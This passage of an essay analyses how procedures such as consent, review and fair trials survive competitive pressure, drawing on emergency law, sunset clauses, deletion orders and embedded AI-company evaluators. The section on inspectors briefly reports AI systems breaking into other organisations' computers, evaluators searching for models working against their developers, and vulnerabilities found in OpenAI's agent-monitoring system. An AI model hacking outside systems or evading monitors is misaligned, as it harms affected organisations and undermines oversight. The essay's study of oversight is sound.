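| Asking authors before AI training | Almost nobody, because few knew | Developers mostly skipped it |
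| Anthropic's promise to pause | Nobody outside the company | Anthropic repealed it |

Some cases fit this pattern badly. Japanese Americans in 1942 knew what the government was doing to them, and several went to court, but judges deferred to the army. So an identifiable group also needs someone willing to enforce its rights. Congress and the president weakened environmental review in 2023 and 2025 by changing the rules, even though many people could sue to enforce it. The power to sue protects a procedure much better against an official who wants to skip it than against a legislature that wants to abolish it.

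Procedures that take little time or effort may not need an enforcer. Anthropic added its Risk Reports voluntarily, and large organisations use many forms that no outsider demands. The explanation that procedures need an enforcer to survive is most plausible for those that take up time an actor would rather spend on winning.

This explanation could also become circular. If a procedure survives, a researcher can always find somebody who seems to have protected it, and if it disappears, the researcher can say that its defenders were too weak. To avoid this, the researcher should record before the race who knows about the procedure, who has a legal right to insist on it, and whether they can stop a decision before it takes effect.

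Competition among American states for data centres could test the explanation that procedures are more likely to survive when people can enforce them. Some states have their own environmental review laws, which let residents sue if an agency skips a review. Others have no such laws but require hearings, a requirement residents can't easily enforce. If states weaken the reviews as quickly as the hearings, after allowing for how much delay each causes, enforcement matters less than this explanation implies.

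It would also count against this explanation if burdensome procedures regularly survived close races without an enforcer. Moderna came close to being an example when it slowed its vaccine trial to recruit more black and Hispanic volunteers, since no rule set how many it needed. But federal health officials were pressing the company to recruit more, and the government was paying for much of the trial.

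## Which legal rules can keep a procedure in force under pressure?

Congress and the president weakened environmental review by rewriting the rules, which left people who could sue with fewer grounds for doing so. A procedure is safer if those who may later want to drop it have already made that difficult or impossible. Philosophers call this precommitment.

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster took his main example from Homer. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, and Ulysses wants to hear it and survive. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he signals them to release him, but they tie him tighter. The plan works because he decides before he is tempted, and because the men who control the ropes can't hear the song.

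Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional view that precommitment is a "cold" decision that forestalls later "hot" ones. He also distinguishes strategic precommitment, which is meant to influence other people, from nonstrategic precommitment. A firm that can't cancel its review protects itself from temptation and may also persuade a rival to keep its own review, though in Gan's model rivals slow down only partly.

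Many writers have described constitutions as a society's way of tying itself to the mast. Elster examined this idea in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) and came to doubt it, partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. One of the old examples supports Seip. Spinoza cited the Persian kings in the Book of Daniel, who couldn't repeal their own laws. In that story, officials who envy Daniel set out to destroy him by persuading the king to sign a law that forbids prayer to anyone but the king for thirty days. Daniel prays to God anyway, and the king, who wants to spare him, has to throw him to the lions.

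A rule that people adopt to restrain others can still protect a procedure. Both software firms would vote for a compulsory review, each mainly to stop the other from skipping it. But Seip's remark is a reason to check whether a rule really applies to the people who wrote it.

### Fair trials in an emergency

The strongest way to protect a procedure is to stop ordinary political decisions from overriding it. More than 170 countries have joined the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 4 of the treaty lets a government suspend some of its duties, but only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government may do only what the situation strictly requires, may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion, and must immediately notify the other members through the UN Secretary-General.

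Some rights remain in force even then, including the right to life, freedom of thought, and the bans on torture, slavery and imprisonment for debt. One form of consent is also protected, because a state may never conduct medical experiments on people without their consent. But the right to a fair trial can be suspended. The governments that drafted the treaty in peacetime therefore left themselves more room to suspend fair trials than to torture or enslave people, which is roughly what the ordering claim would lead us to expect.

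The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the treaty, has tried to close this gap. According to the compilation *Derogations*, the Committee still accepted in 1984 that states might depart from normal trial procedures if an emergency strictly required it. The Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) is much stricter. Even in an emergency, only a court may convict someone of a crime, courts must presume the defendant innocent, and a detainee must be able to ask a court to decide without delay whether his detention is lawful.

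The Committee's first main argument was that the laws of war already guarantee parts of a fair trial during armed conflict, so a lesser emergency can't justify less. Its second was that some rights that can never be suspended need a procedure to protect them. For example, states may never kill people arbitrarily, and executing someone after an unfair trial would be arbitrary, so a trial that may end in a death sentence must meet every ordinary requirement. This second argument protects procedure for the sake of results, so it would give less support to protecting a hearing whose main value is that people get a say. *Revisiting General Comment No. 29 of the United Nations Human Rights Committee* (2004) criticises the Committee's reasoning but not its conclusions. The American Convention on Human Rights needs less interpretation because Article 27 expressly forbids states to suspend the judicial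 guarantees that protect the rights it lists as protected in every emergency, as the Atlas of Torture notes.

In the race calculation, entrenchment adds a penalty for skipping the procedure. The penalty depends on who will impose it, and the Committee can't free a prisoner or fine a government. In the same comment, it complained that states had failed to report emergencies, some of which it discovered only by chance while reading their periodic reports. Six months after the Committee adopted the comment, the United States, a party to the treaty since 1992, began holding men at Guantánamo Bay. The government maintained that the treaty didn't apply outside US territory. The men gained access to a judge only about six years later, through a Supreme Court ruling.

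### Votes that get harder to win

A rule that forbids emergency powers altogether may simply break when people are frightened. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, argued that after a terrorist attack politicians will sacrifice rights if respecting them means paralysis. He would therefore let governments detain suspects on less evidence than usual, but make this harder to continue every few months. In a parliament of 200 members who all vote, his scheme would work like this:

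| Period | Support needed | Votes to continue | Votes to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if parliament isn't sitting | None | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 101 | 100 |
| Next two months | 60% | 120 | 81 |
| Next two months | 70% | 140 | 61 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 160 | 41 |

The scheme reduces what a government can gain by suspending a procedure, because the government can't expect to keep its emergency powers for long. It also gives the government a reason to use those powers mildly, since it will soon need its opponents' votes. Ackerman saw that needing those votes would tempt officials to hide their mistakes, so he would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to every document.

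No country seems to have adopted the whole scheme, so the evidence is indirect. Ackerman drew on the Roman Republic, which could appoint a dictator in a crisis for at most six months. The consuls chose the dictator but couldn't choose themselves. Ackerman reports that Rome had about ninety dictators over three centuries and that none overstayed his term. But the office later fell out of use. Sulla, backed by an army, revived it in 82 BC, and a new law gave him the post without a time limit.

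Some evidence also suggests that enough legislators would object. Ackerman found that 115 members of the House of Representatives had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 percent of fifteen issues in the Congress that passed the Patriot Act. At his highest threshold, 88 votes would end an emergency. But only 66 members had voted against the Act, so he is relying on more of them being willing to object as the fear subsides.

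Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted that requiring repeated votes would limit emergency rule. They argued that groups that already mostly agree tend to become more extreme as they deliberate, so repeated votes could draw hesitant members into the majority. Politicians would also struggle to explain to grieving families why an attack that killed a dozen people at a shopping mall was not an emergency. If attacks came every five years and each emergency lasted six months, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

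They had two further objections that apply to other races too. A government can get the powers it wants through ordinary legislation, as it did with the Patriot Act, without declaring an emergency. And each new attack will make the last emergency rules seem too weak, so legislators will amend the framework. Ackerman proposed a statute because he thought a constitutional amendment had no chance in America, but 51 percent of Congress, with the president's signature, could repeal the statute's 80 percent requirement.

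Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, replied that his critics relied too much on judges, who had never stopped a president from talking the country into war. He conceded that no constitution can guard against the worst leader. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objected that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy, because a president who dominates Congress in a panic can probably also stop it from passing a law against such domination. Ackerman's best answer is that Congress should pass the law while things are calm, but he expected President Bush to oppose it bitterly.

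### Powers with an end date

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a deadlock ends the power instead of preserving it. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance of a majority for repealing an emergency power, a 50 percent chance of a majority for keeping it, and a 30 percent chance of deadlock. Without an end date, the power has a 41 percent chance of lasting four years (0.8^4). If it expires every year unless renewed, the chance is about 6 percent (0.5^4).

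An end date limits how long a competitor can benefit from a suspended procedure, but it helps only if the pressure has eased by then. Wars usually end, whereas economic rivals will still be competing when the suspension comes up for renewal, and the arguments for it will sound as good as before.

Researchers don't have a reliable figure for how often legislatures renew temporary powers. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted a dearth of empirical studies, and the foreword to a report by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) says much the same. Individual cases have ended very differently:

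| Temporary power | What happened |
|---|---|
| French state of emergency, from November 2015 | Parliament extended it six times, then made its main powers permanent |
| British detention for up to 28 days without charge, from 2006 | Parliament renewed it until 2011, when the government let the limit fall back to 14 days |
| Canadian preventive arrest of terrorism suspects, from 2001 | It expired in 2007, and parliament brought it back in 2013 |
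| American emergency over Iran, from November 1979 | Presidents have renewed it ever since |

The procedure came back in the British and Canadian cases, and the Canadian suspects kept it for six years. France lifted its emergency on 1 November 2017, two days after enacting the permanent law. Judged only by the end of the emergency, the French case would wrongly count as a success. The Patriot Act resembles the French case because Congress made most of its temporary sections permanent.

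The Iranian emergency shows how much the effect of a time limit depends on who can extend it. In the 1970s, a Senate committee found that four outdated emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, as Becky Little recounts for the History Channel. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, a declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president himself renews it by publishing a notice, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* dates the latest notice for Iran to 5 November 2025, 46 years after the first declaration.

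Congress can vote to end such an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did twice in 2019 over his border wall. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In the parliament of 200, opponents would need 134 votes to stop an emergency under the American rule and 41 under Ackerman's final threshold. Presidents have declared 89 emergencies since 1976, according to UCF Global Perspectives' *Understanding Emergency Declarations* (2025). Many only impose sanctions on foreigners, so the total overstates how often presidents have suspended procedures at home. Still, Diamond (2026) writes in *One Emergency After Another* that Trump has used emergency powers more than any previous president, and cites Justice Jackson's warning that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

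A legislature may vote without deliberating. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that a House of Commons committee spent 32 minutes considering whether to renew a law on controlling terrorism suspects for another five years. Members of parliament often cannot judge whether a power has worked because the government holds the information they need.

An end date can also make a procedure easier to suspend. Molloy and colleagues' foreword describes this effect as an advantage, because sunset clauses reassure critics and so help a law to pass. Tribe and Gudridge consider the same reassurance a danger, because it makes people more forgiving when they should be most on guard. If a sunset clause wins the last votes needed to grant a power that the government later makes permanent, the procedure would have been safer without the clause.

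*Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) defends sunset clauses by looking at laws that lacked them. Congress authorised force against the planners of the September 11 attacks in 2001 and against Iraq in 2002, and set no end date for either. The Iraq authorisation was still in force when Lauenroth wrote, more than thirteen years after American troops had first left the country. Lauenroth argues that an end date would almost certainly have narrowed the 2001 authorisation and removed the potential for abusing the 2002 one. The comparison is fair, because without an end date Congress did not have to hold even a hurried renewal debate. But the argument is hard to prove, because nobody can observe the debates that an end date would have forced.

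### Losing the prize

The rules described so far let a competitor keep whatever it won while the procedure was suspended. Another kind of rule makes the result worthless if the competitor skipped the procedure. The American approval process for vaccines did this in advance by keeping untested vaccines off the market.

Suppose the hospitals in the software race may cancel the winner's contract if it skipped its review. With a captured benefit of 15, a firm expects 65 if both firms hold reviews and 70 if it alone skips. A 10 percent risk of cancellation lowers the 70 to 63, so the firm does better by holding its review. If the rival skips, the firm expects 45 from holding its review and 50 from skipping it, and the same risk lowers the 50 to 45. Any risk above 10 percent therefore makes holding the review the better choice whatever the rival does. But if the firm captures no benefit from the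 procedure, as when it asks permission to use someone's portrait, it expects only 30 from keeping the procedure when the rival skips. The risk must then exceed 40 percent to bring the 50 below 30.

Courts have used this device the longest. Under the exclusionary rule, American prosecutors generally can't use evidence police found in an unconstitutional search. The Supreme Court applied the rule to federal courts in 1914 and to state courts in 1961. A deputy police commissioner in New York later explained that before 1961 his officers had rarely bothered with search warrants, because the courts admitted the evidence anyway.

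Some officers apparently kept searching as before and changed their testimony instead. After the 1961 ruling, New York's narcotics police testified much more often that a suspect had dropped his drugs on the ground, where they could pick them up without a warrant. The rule also does nothing about an officer who searches people to harass them and doesn't care about a conviction. Excluding reliable evidence can let a guilty person go free, though this seems to be rare. The legal scholar Thomas Davies estimated in 1983 that prosecutors lost between 0.6 and 2.35 percent of felony arrests because of illegal searches. The figure could be low because the police are careful, or because judges are reluctant to exclude evidence. The Supreme Court made exclusion rarer in 1984, when it allowed evidence from officers who had reasonably relied on a defective warrant.

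The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has used a similar remedy against AI developers. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used some customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC accused it of misleading customers about this and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. In 2021 the company had to delete the wrongly kept photos, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos and videos. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the idea to the earlier case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, the lawyers Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took the Everalbum decision as a sign that regulators would not hesitate to have a whole model scrapped.

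Several similar orders followed:

| Company | Year | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' permission |
| Ring (Amazon's doorbell cameras) | 2023 | Models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid (pharmacies) | 2023 | Algorithms developed from shoppers' images in its facial recognition system |

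None of these orders concerned a large language model, and the FTC doesn't appear to have made any developer delete one. Anthropic's settlement with authors cost it $1.5 billion but didn't require it to delete its models.

This remedy is harder to use against large models. Nobody can remove one person's photographs from a trained model, so the developer may have to scrap the model and train another. A regulator can demand this of a small photo app. It will hesitate to demand it for a model that cost a billion dollars and that hospitals and schools use every day, especially if the improper data was a tiny part of the whole. Regulators may therefore be least likely to use the remedy against the developers who would lose the most from it.

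The order may also come too late. Suppose a model earns $10 million a month for 18 months, until a better one replaces it. An order after six months costs the developer $120 million, but an order after 20 months costs it nothing, and the developer keeps the customers it won. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had launched a newer facial recognition model that did not use its old users' data before the FTC announced the settlement.

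A regulator can also lose interest. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, the FTC is paying less attention to the use of personal information in training under its new leadership. In December 2025 the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates (December 22-26, 2025)* (2026) reports that it did so in line with President Trump's executive order on AI and the AI Action Plan, which declared a race for global dominance. The Rytr order hadn't required the company to delete a model, but the FTC could presumably reopen a deletion order on the same ground, at least if the company hadn't yet complied.

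### Who can switch the rule off, and whom does it bind?

| Device | Can the racer switch it off? | Does it bind rivals abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Not lawfully, but it can ignore the Committee | Only countries that have joined |
| Rising thresholds | Yes, if they are in a statute and it has a majority | No |
| Sunset clause | Yes, by renewing the power or making it permanent | No |
| Exclusion of evidence | The police can't, though courts can narrow the rule | No |
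| Deletion orders | The company can't, though the agency can | Only if the agency can reach them |

The first three devices restrain the same governments that make the rules, so these devices work only if a government obeys a restraint it could remove or defy. Article 4 is formally the hardest to escape. The treaty has no exit clause, and after North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the Human Rights Committee concluded in General Comment 26 that members can't withdraw. But China signed the treaty in 1998 and has never ratified it, so an American official who wants to cut a procedure short can say that the main rival isn't bound. The treaty also doesn't directly bind private companies.

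When the competitor is a company, someone else enforces the rule, so the company can't drop it under pressure. But the enforcer may come under the same pressure. If the FTC sees its own country as a competitor in AI, it shares the companies' temptation to set the rule aside. Courts are less exposed to competition than agencies, but wartime pressure still led judges to defer to the army in 1942.

A rule that takes away the prize can reach a foreign rival if the prize lies within the country that makes the rule. A German vaccine maker needed the FDA's permission to sell in America just as an American one did. Similarly, a recital to the European Union's AI Act says that developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe should respect European copyright opt-outs wherever they train, though a recital only guides interpretation and doesn't itself create a duty. If regulators can enforce this,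 a developer gains nothing in Europe by moving its training to a country with looser rules, and European developers have less reason to complain that consent handicaps only them. But the threat of losing European sales doesn't affect a foreign developer that sells only at home or an army that builds AI for its own use.

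## Who can be given the task of defending procedure?

The hospitals in the software race can't cancel a contract over a skipped review unless somebody tells them the firm skipped it. Patients rarely find out in time, and few would pay for an investigation. A legislature can give someone the job of objecting on their behalf. It can also require most of a procedure to be settled in advance, so that following it takes little time under pressure. Companies sometimes adopt these measures voluntarily, but they can then reverse them.

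### An advocate in a secret court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may secretly monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Its judges normally hear only the government's side, because a suspect who knew about the hearing would change his behaviour. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 requires the court to keep a list of at least five outside lawyers who can argue for privacy and civil liberties. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate, and it may appoint one in any other case. The lawyer has no right to appeal the ruling.

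The court rarely used its power to appoint outside lawyers at first. In 2017 it received 1,614 applications and appointed nobody. In three matters that year, it told the government that it was considering an appointment, and the government then dropped the application or changed it to avoid the new legal question. So the outside lawyers had some influence without arguing a case. Even without them, the judges rejected 26 applications completely and another 50 in part. The United States Code's *Title 50* requires the federal courts' administrative office to publish the number of appointments each year, which shows the public how often the lawyers take part. But the office isn't allowed to publish the court's findings that an appointment was inappropriate, so the public can't check the court's reasons for leaving the lawyers out.

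A more serious weakness is that the court must consider appointing an outside lawyer only when the law is unclear, although the government may also have its facts wrong. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, without any outside lawyer taking part. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to involve outside lawyers in more cases, but the bill it was amending never became law.

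Involving them in every case might now be practical. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports that the court received 352 applications in 2024. If a lawyer spent 20 hours on each, the work would occupy about four people full time. Urgent surveillance needn't be delayed, because in an emergency the Attorney General can authorise it and apply to the court within seven days.

### A third seat at the table

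An advocate or inspector who deals with the same people for years may start to see things their way. Political scientists call a regulator "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that the conditions that make regulation work well also make capture easier. An inspector who has visited a factory for ten years knows when to trust its manager, so he can forgive an honest mistake and save both sides a lawsuit, but the same discretion lets him overlook deliberate violations without anyone else knowing.

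Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which gives a public-interest group a formal place in regulation. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same power to sue or prosecute. Suppose the scheduling firm gains $5 million by skipping its review, and winning over the regulator would cost it $3 million in lobbying and well-paid jobs for former officials, so skipping pays. If the firm also had to spend $3 million to win over a patients' association, it would hold the review. They would also let groups compete for the seat, so a firm that won over one group might soon face a tougher one.

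This reduces free riding but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody must still pay people to read the documents. The industries in Bagley's air pollution example could afford to do so. A group may also be more hostile to a firm than the people it represents are, and block a settlement those people would have welcomed.

Some workplaces have a similar arrangement. Under a 1985 law in the Australian state of Victoria, workers elect safety representatives, who can order work to stop if it poses an immediate danger and they have consulted the employer. Workers know the machines, are on site every day and already have a union to support their representative. Patients and authors seldom have any of these advantages.

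### Inspectors inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would report incidents, help assess the company's models and training, and check that it follows its safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Amodei's pledge in full.

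The companies had begun to carry this out by late November:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with access like that of risk staff | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for signs that models work against their developers | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact |
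| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only internally |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in one large training run | OpenAI can redact |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitors training and helps fix problems | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers |

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has the most access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use most of the internal systems that the company's own risk assessors use. They can't see customer data, privileged legal documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can black out narrowly defined passages, and METR can publicly question those redactions.

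METR soon had reason to use that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could have helped other developers go faster. That may well be true, and withholding the information could make the race safer. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, much as the judges in the surveillance court had to trust the FBI's account of Carter Page.

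OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they can't read Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to one another. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

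In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four agreements with evaluators covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Amodei's proposal did cover this, and it was the part that would have protected procedure most directly. An evaluator can find that a model is well behaved without learning whether the company held a review it had promised. thezvi still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and all four evaluators are credible.

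It is too early to judge most of this work. Apollo announced on 16 November that it would spend four months at OpenAI, so it can't finish before mid-March. Less ambitious inspections have already found faults. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

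### Who pays the inspector?

The AI companies choose their evaluators. METR accepts no payment for assessing them, though it does accept free use of their models, and donors had promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

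An experiment on pollution audits suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories and changed the rules for about half of them. For this group, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other engineers rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several rules together, it is unclear how much the central fund contributed.

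Money isn't the only source of influence. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and the two organisations are socially too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, and those supervisors can also grow too friendly with the banks. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim studied how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found staff who deferred to the banks, and one told him that capture had set in within three weeks.

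A law could make inspection compulsory. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. A company could not have cancelled these audits to catch up with a rival, but it would still have chosen and paid its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. A public register could exclude unqualified firms, but the state would have to assign auditors itself to remove the company's influence over an auditor who wants to be hired again.

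### Employees

Employees often know about a skipped review before any inspector does, and they have power because they are hard to replace. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies called for slower AI development. Amodei took up the cause, under a similar title, in the essay containing his September pledge. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he wrote it after researchers had left his company and voiced concerns about existential threats. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their training for safety reasons that summer. But the companies' AI systems had just broken into other organisations' computers, which would have worried executives even without the letter.

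Employees may be less willing to speak after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in October. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and an outsider can't tell who is right. Former colleagues told one of the two that they were now afraid to speak. If that fear spreads, evaluators will learn less, whatever the true reason for the dismissals.

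The law gives employees only partial protection. In 2025 California banned large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to the right people inside the company. The ban doesn't list reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an engineer who tells the Attorney General that her employer is hiding a dangerous test result has clearer protection than one who tells METR.

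Staff don't always defend procedure either. OpenAI's board was the one body that could overrule the chief executive, Altman. When it dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless it brought him back, and it did. They had a reasonable complaint, since the board had barely explained its decision. Many also owned shares they were about to sell at a high price.

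### Consent when nobody can answer

Sometimes asking for consent really does take too long. A person whose epileptic seizure won't stop may suffer brain damage within minutes and can't discuss a clinical trial. American researchers can still test emergency treatments on such patients under a rule the FDA adopted in 1996. The full text is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An institutional review board, the committee that must approve medical research, can waive individual consent only under these conditions:

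1. The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial is necessary to find out what works. A doctor with no part in the trial must agree with the board's findings.
2. The patients can't consent, the treatment must begin before anyone could get permission from a legal representative, and researchers can't reasonably identify future patients in advance.
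3. The treatment might help the patients themselves, earlier research supports it, and the risks are reasonable.
4. Researchers couldn't practicably run the trial without the waiver.
5. Researchers work out how long after the emergency begins the treatment can still help. They commit to using that time to look for a legal representative and ask for consent. If they can't find one, they try to reach another family member, who may object.
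6. Before the trial, they consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits. Afterwards they publish the results.
7. An independent committee monitors the data during the trial.
8. Researchers tell the patient or the family about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient can leave it without penalty.

If a board refuses to approve a trial, the company behind it must tell the FDA and any other board considering the same or an equivalent trial. This makes it harder to keep asking until a lenient board says yes.

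Preparing all this can take months, but the rule barely delays treatment once a patient needs it. In a trial that used the waiver, paramedics gave 893 patients with prolonged seizures either an injection into muscle or a drug through a vein. The seizures had stopped before arrival at hospital in 73 percent of patients given the injection into muscle and 63 percent of those treated through a vein. Doctors could not have learned this if they had needed each patient's consent first.

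The evidence on community consultation is less clear. Neal Dickert and colleagues interviewed people from the seizure trial, or their relatives, and most were glad to have been included. But these people already knew how the treatment had turned out. In a 2015 review, Fehr, Pentz and Dickert found that support for such trials varied with the question researchers asked and how they consulted people. A company that wants approval can therefore to some extent choose a method that produces it. The rule sets no minimum number of participants and doesn't let the community veto a trial.

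Consultation also failed to prevent a badly disputed trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute. Ambulance crews gave it to injured patients, which was easy to justify because ambulances rarely carried blood. Researchers then continued it for up to 12 hours in hospitals that had donated blood. Critics objected that the first condition no longer held, because blood was a satisfactory treatment. About thirty hospitals took part anyway. Within 30 days, 13.4 percent of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The disputed point was technical, and the review boards were better placed than a public meeting to catch it.

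Consultation can't replace a patient's own consent, just as a platform's default setting can't show what each user wants. The rule's other conditions make up for some of the loss, especially the requirement that the trial might help the people who can't be asked. AI developers couldn't meet that condition by pointing out that chatbots benefit the public. They would also struggle to show that the people affected can't be asked, at least for books, because publishers know how to reach many authors. But developers could copy the rule's timing. An authors' organisation could agree on terms before the next model is due, so that a developer in a hurry would need to contact only one office.

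### An agreement among rivals

Competitors can also protect a procedure by promising one another to keep it. With a captured benefit of 15, each software firm expects 65 if both hold their reviews and 50 if both skip them. A firm that skips alone expects 70, so each needs to know that the other isn't cheating. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the rival discovers the cheating in time to skip its own review too. A cheat then expects

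70 − 20*q*,

which is less than 65 if *q* is above 25 percent. The inspectors needn't catch every cheat. But if the firms captured nothing from the procedure, as when they ask people for permission to use their portraits, each would expect only 50 from keeping the agreement. A cheat would then do better at any *q* below 100 percent, so the agreement would also need a penalty.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They promised to monitor their systems and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Like the vaccine makers' pledge in 2020, the accord carries no legal penalty. But the vaccines also needed FDA authorization, whereas no agency has to approve an AI model before its release.

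Procedures have an advantage over substantive goals in agreements among rivals because compliance is easier to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing AI companies may be premature, because no settled method can measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A promise to make only safe models is therefore nearly impossible to check. An inspector can much more easily check whether a company waited two months or let residents comment before a launch, but can't check whether anyone listened.

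Rivals can inspect one another. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found worrying behaviour in two of OpenAI's models, especially when a user wanted help with something harmful. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them. But companies are especially unwilling to show competitors their unreleased models, so mutual inspection is least likely before release, when it would reveal the most.

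Competition law may prevent a stronger agreement. American law forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, even for a good cause. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for buyers. Suspicion of such agreements is sometimes justified. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a government lawsuit over an arrangement they had presented as cooperation on research. The government had accused them of agreeing to hold back equipment for reducing pollution.

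An agreement to let in auditors is probably legally safer than one to release models more slowly, because auditors don't directly limit what a company sells. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements among rival companies and give those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for makers of medical supplies in 2020. But companies would need the government's approval for each agreement, and an administration that wants its country to win the race may not give it.

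### Who can stop a decision?

The arrangements differ most in what happens when a defender objects:

| Defender | Who chooses it | What it sees | Delay | Can it stop the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court's outside lawyer | The court | Material the court considers relevant | Short | No, but the judge can |
| Public-interest group | Groups compete for the seat | All that the regulator sees | Depends on the negotiations | Only through a court |
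| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what risk staff see | Almost none | No |
| Employees | Their employer | What their work shows them | None unless they refuse to work | Only if many act together |
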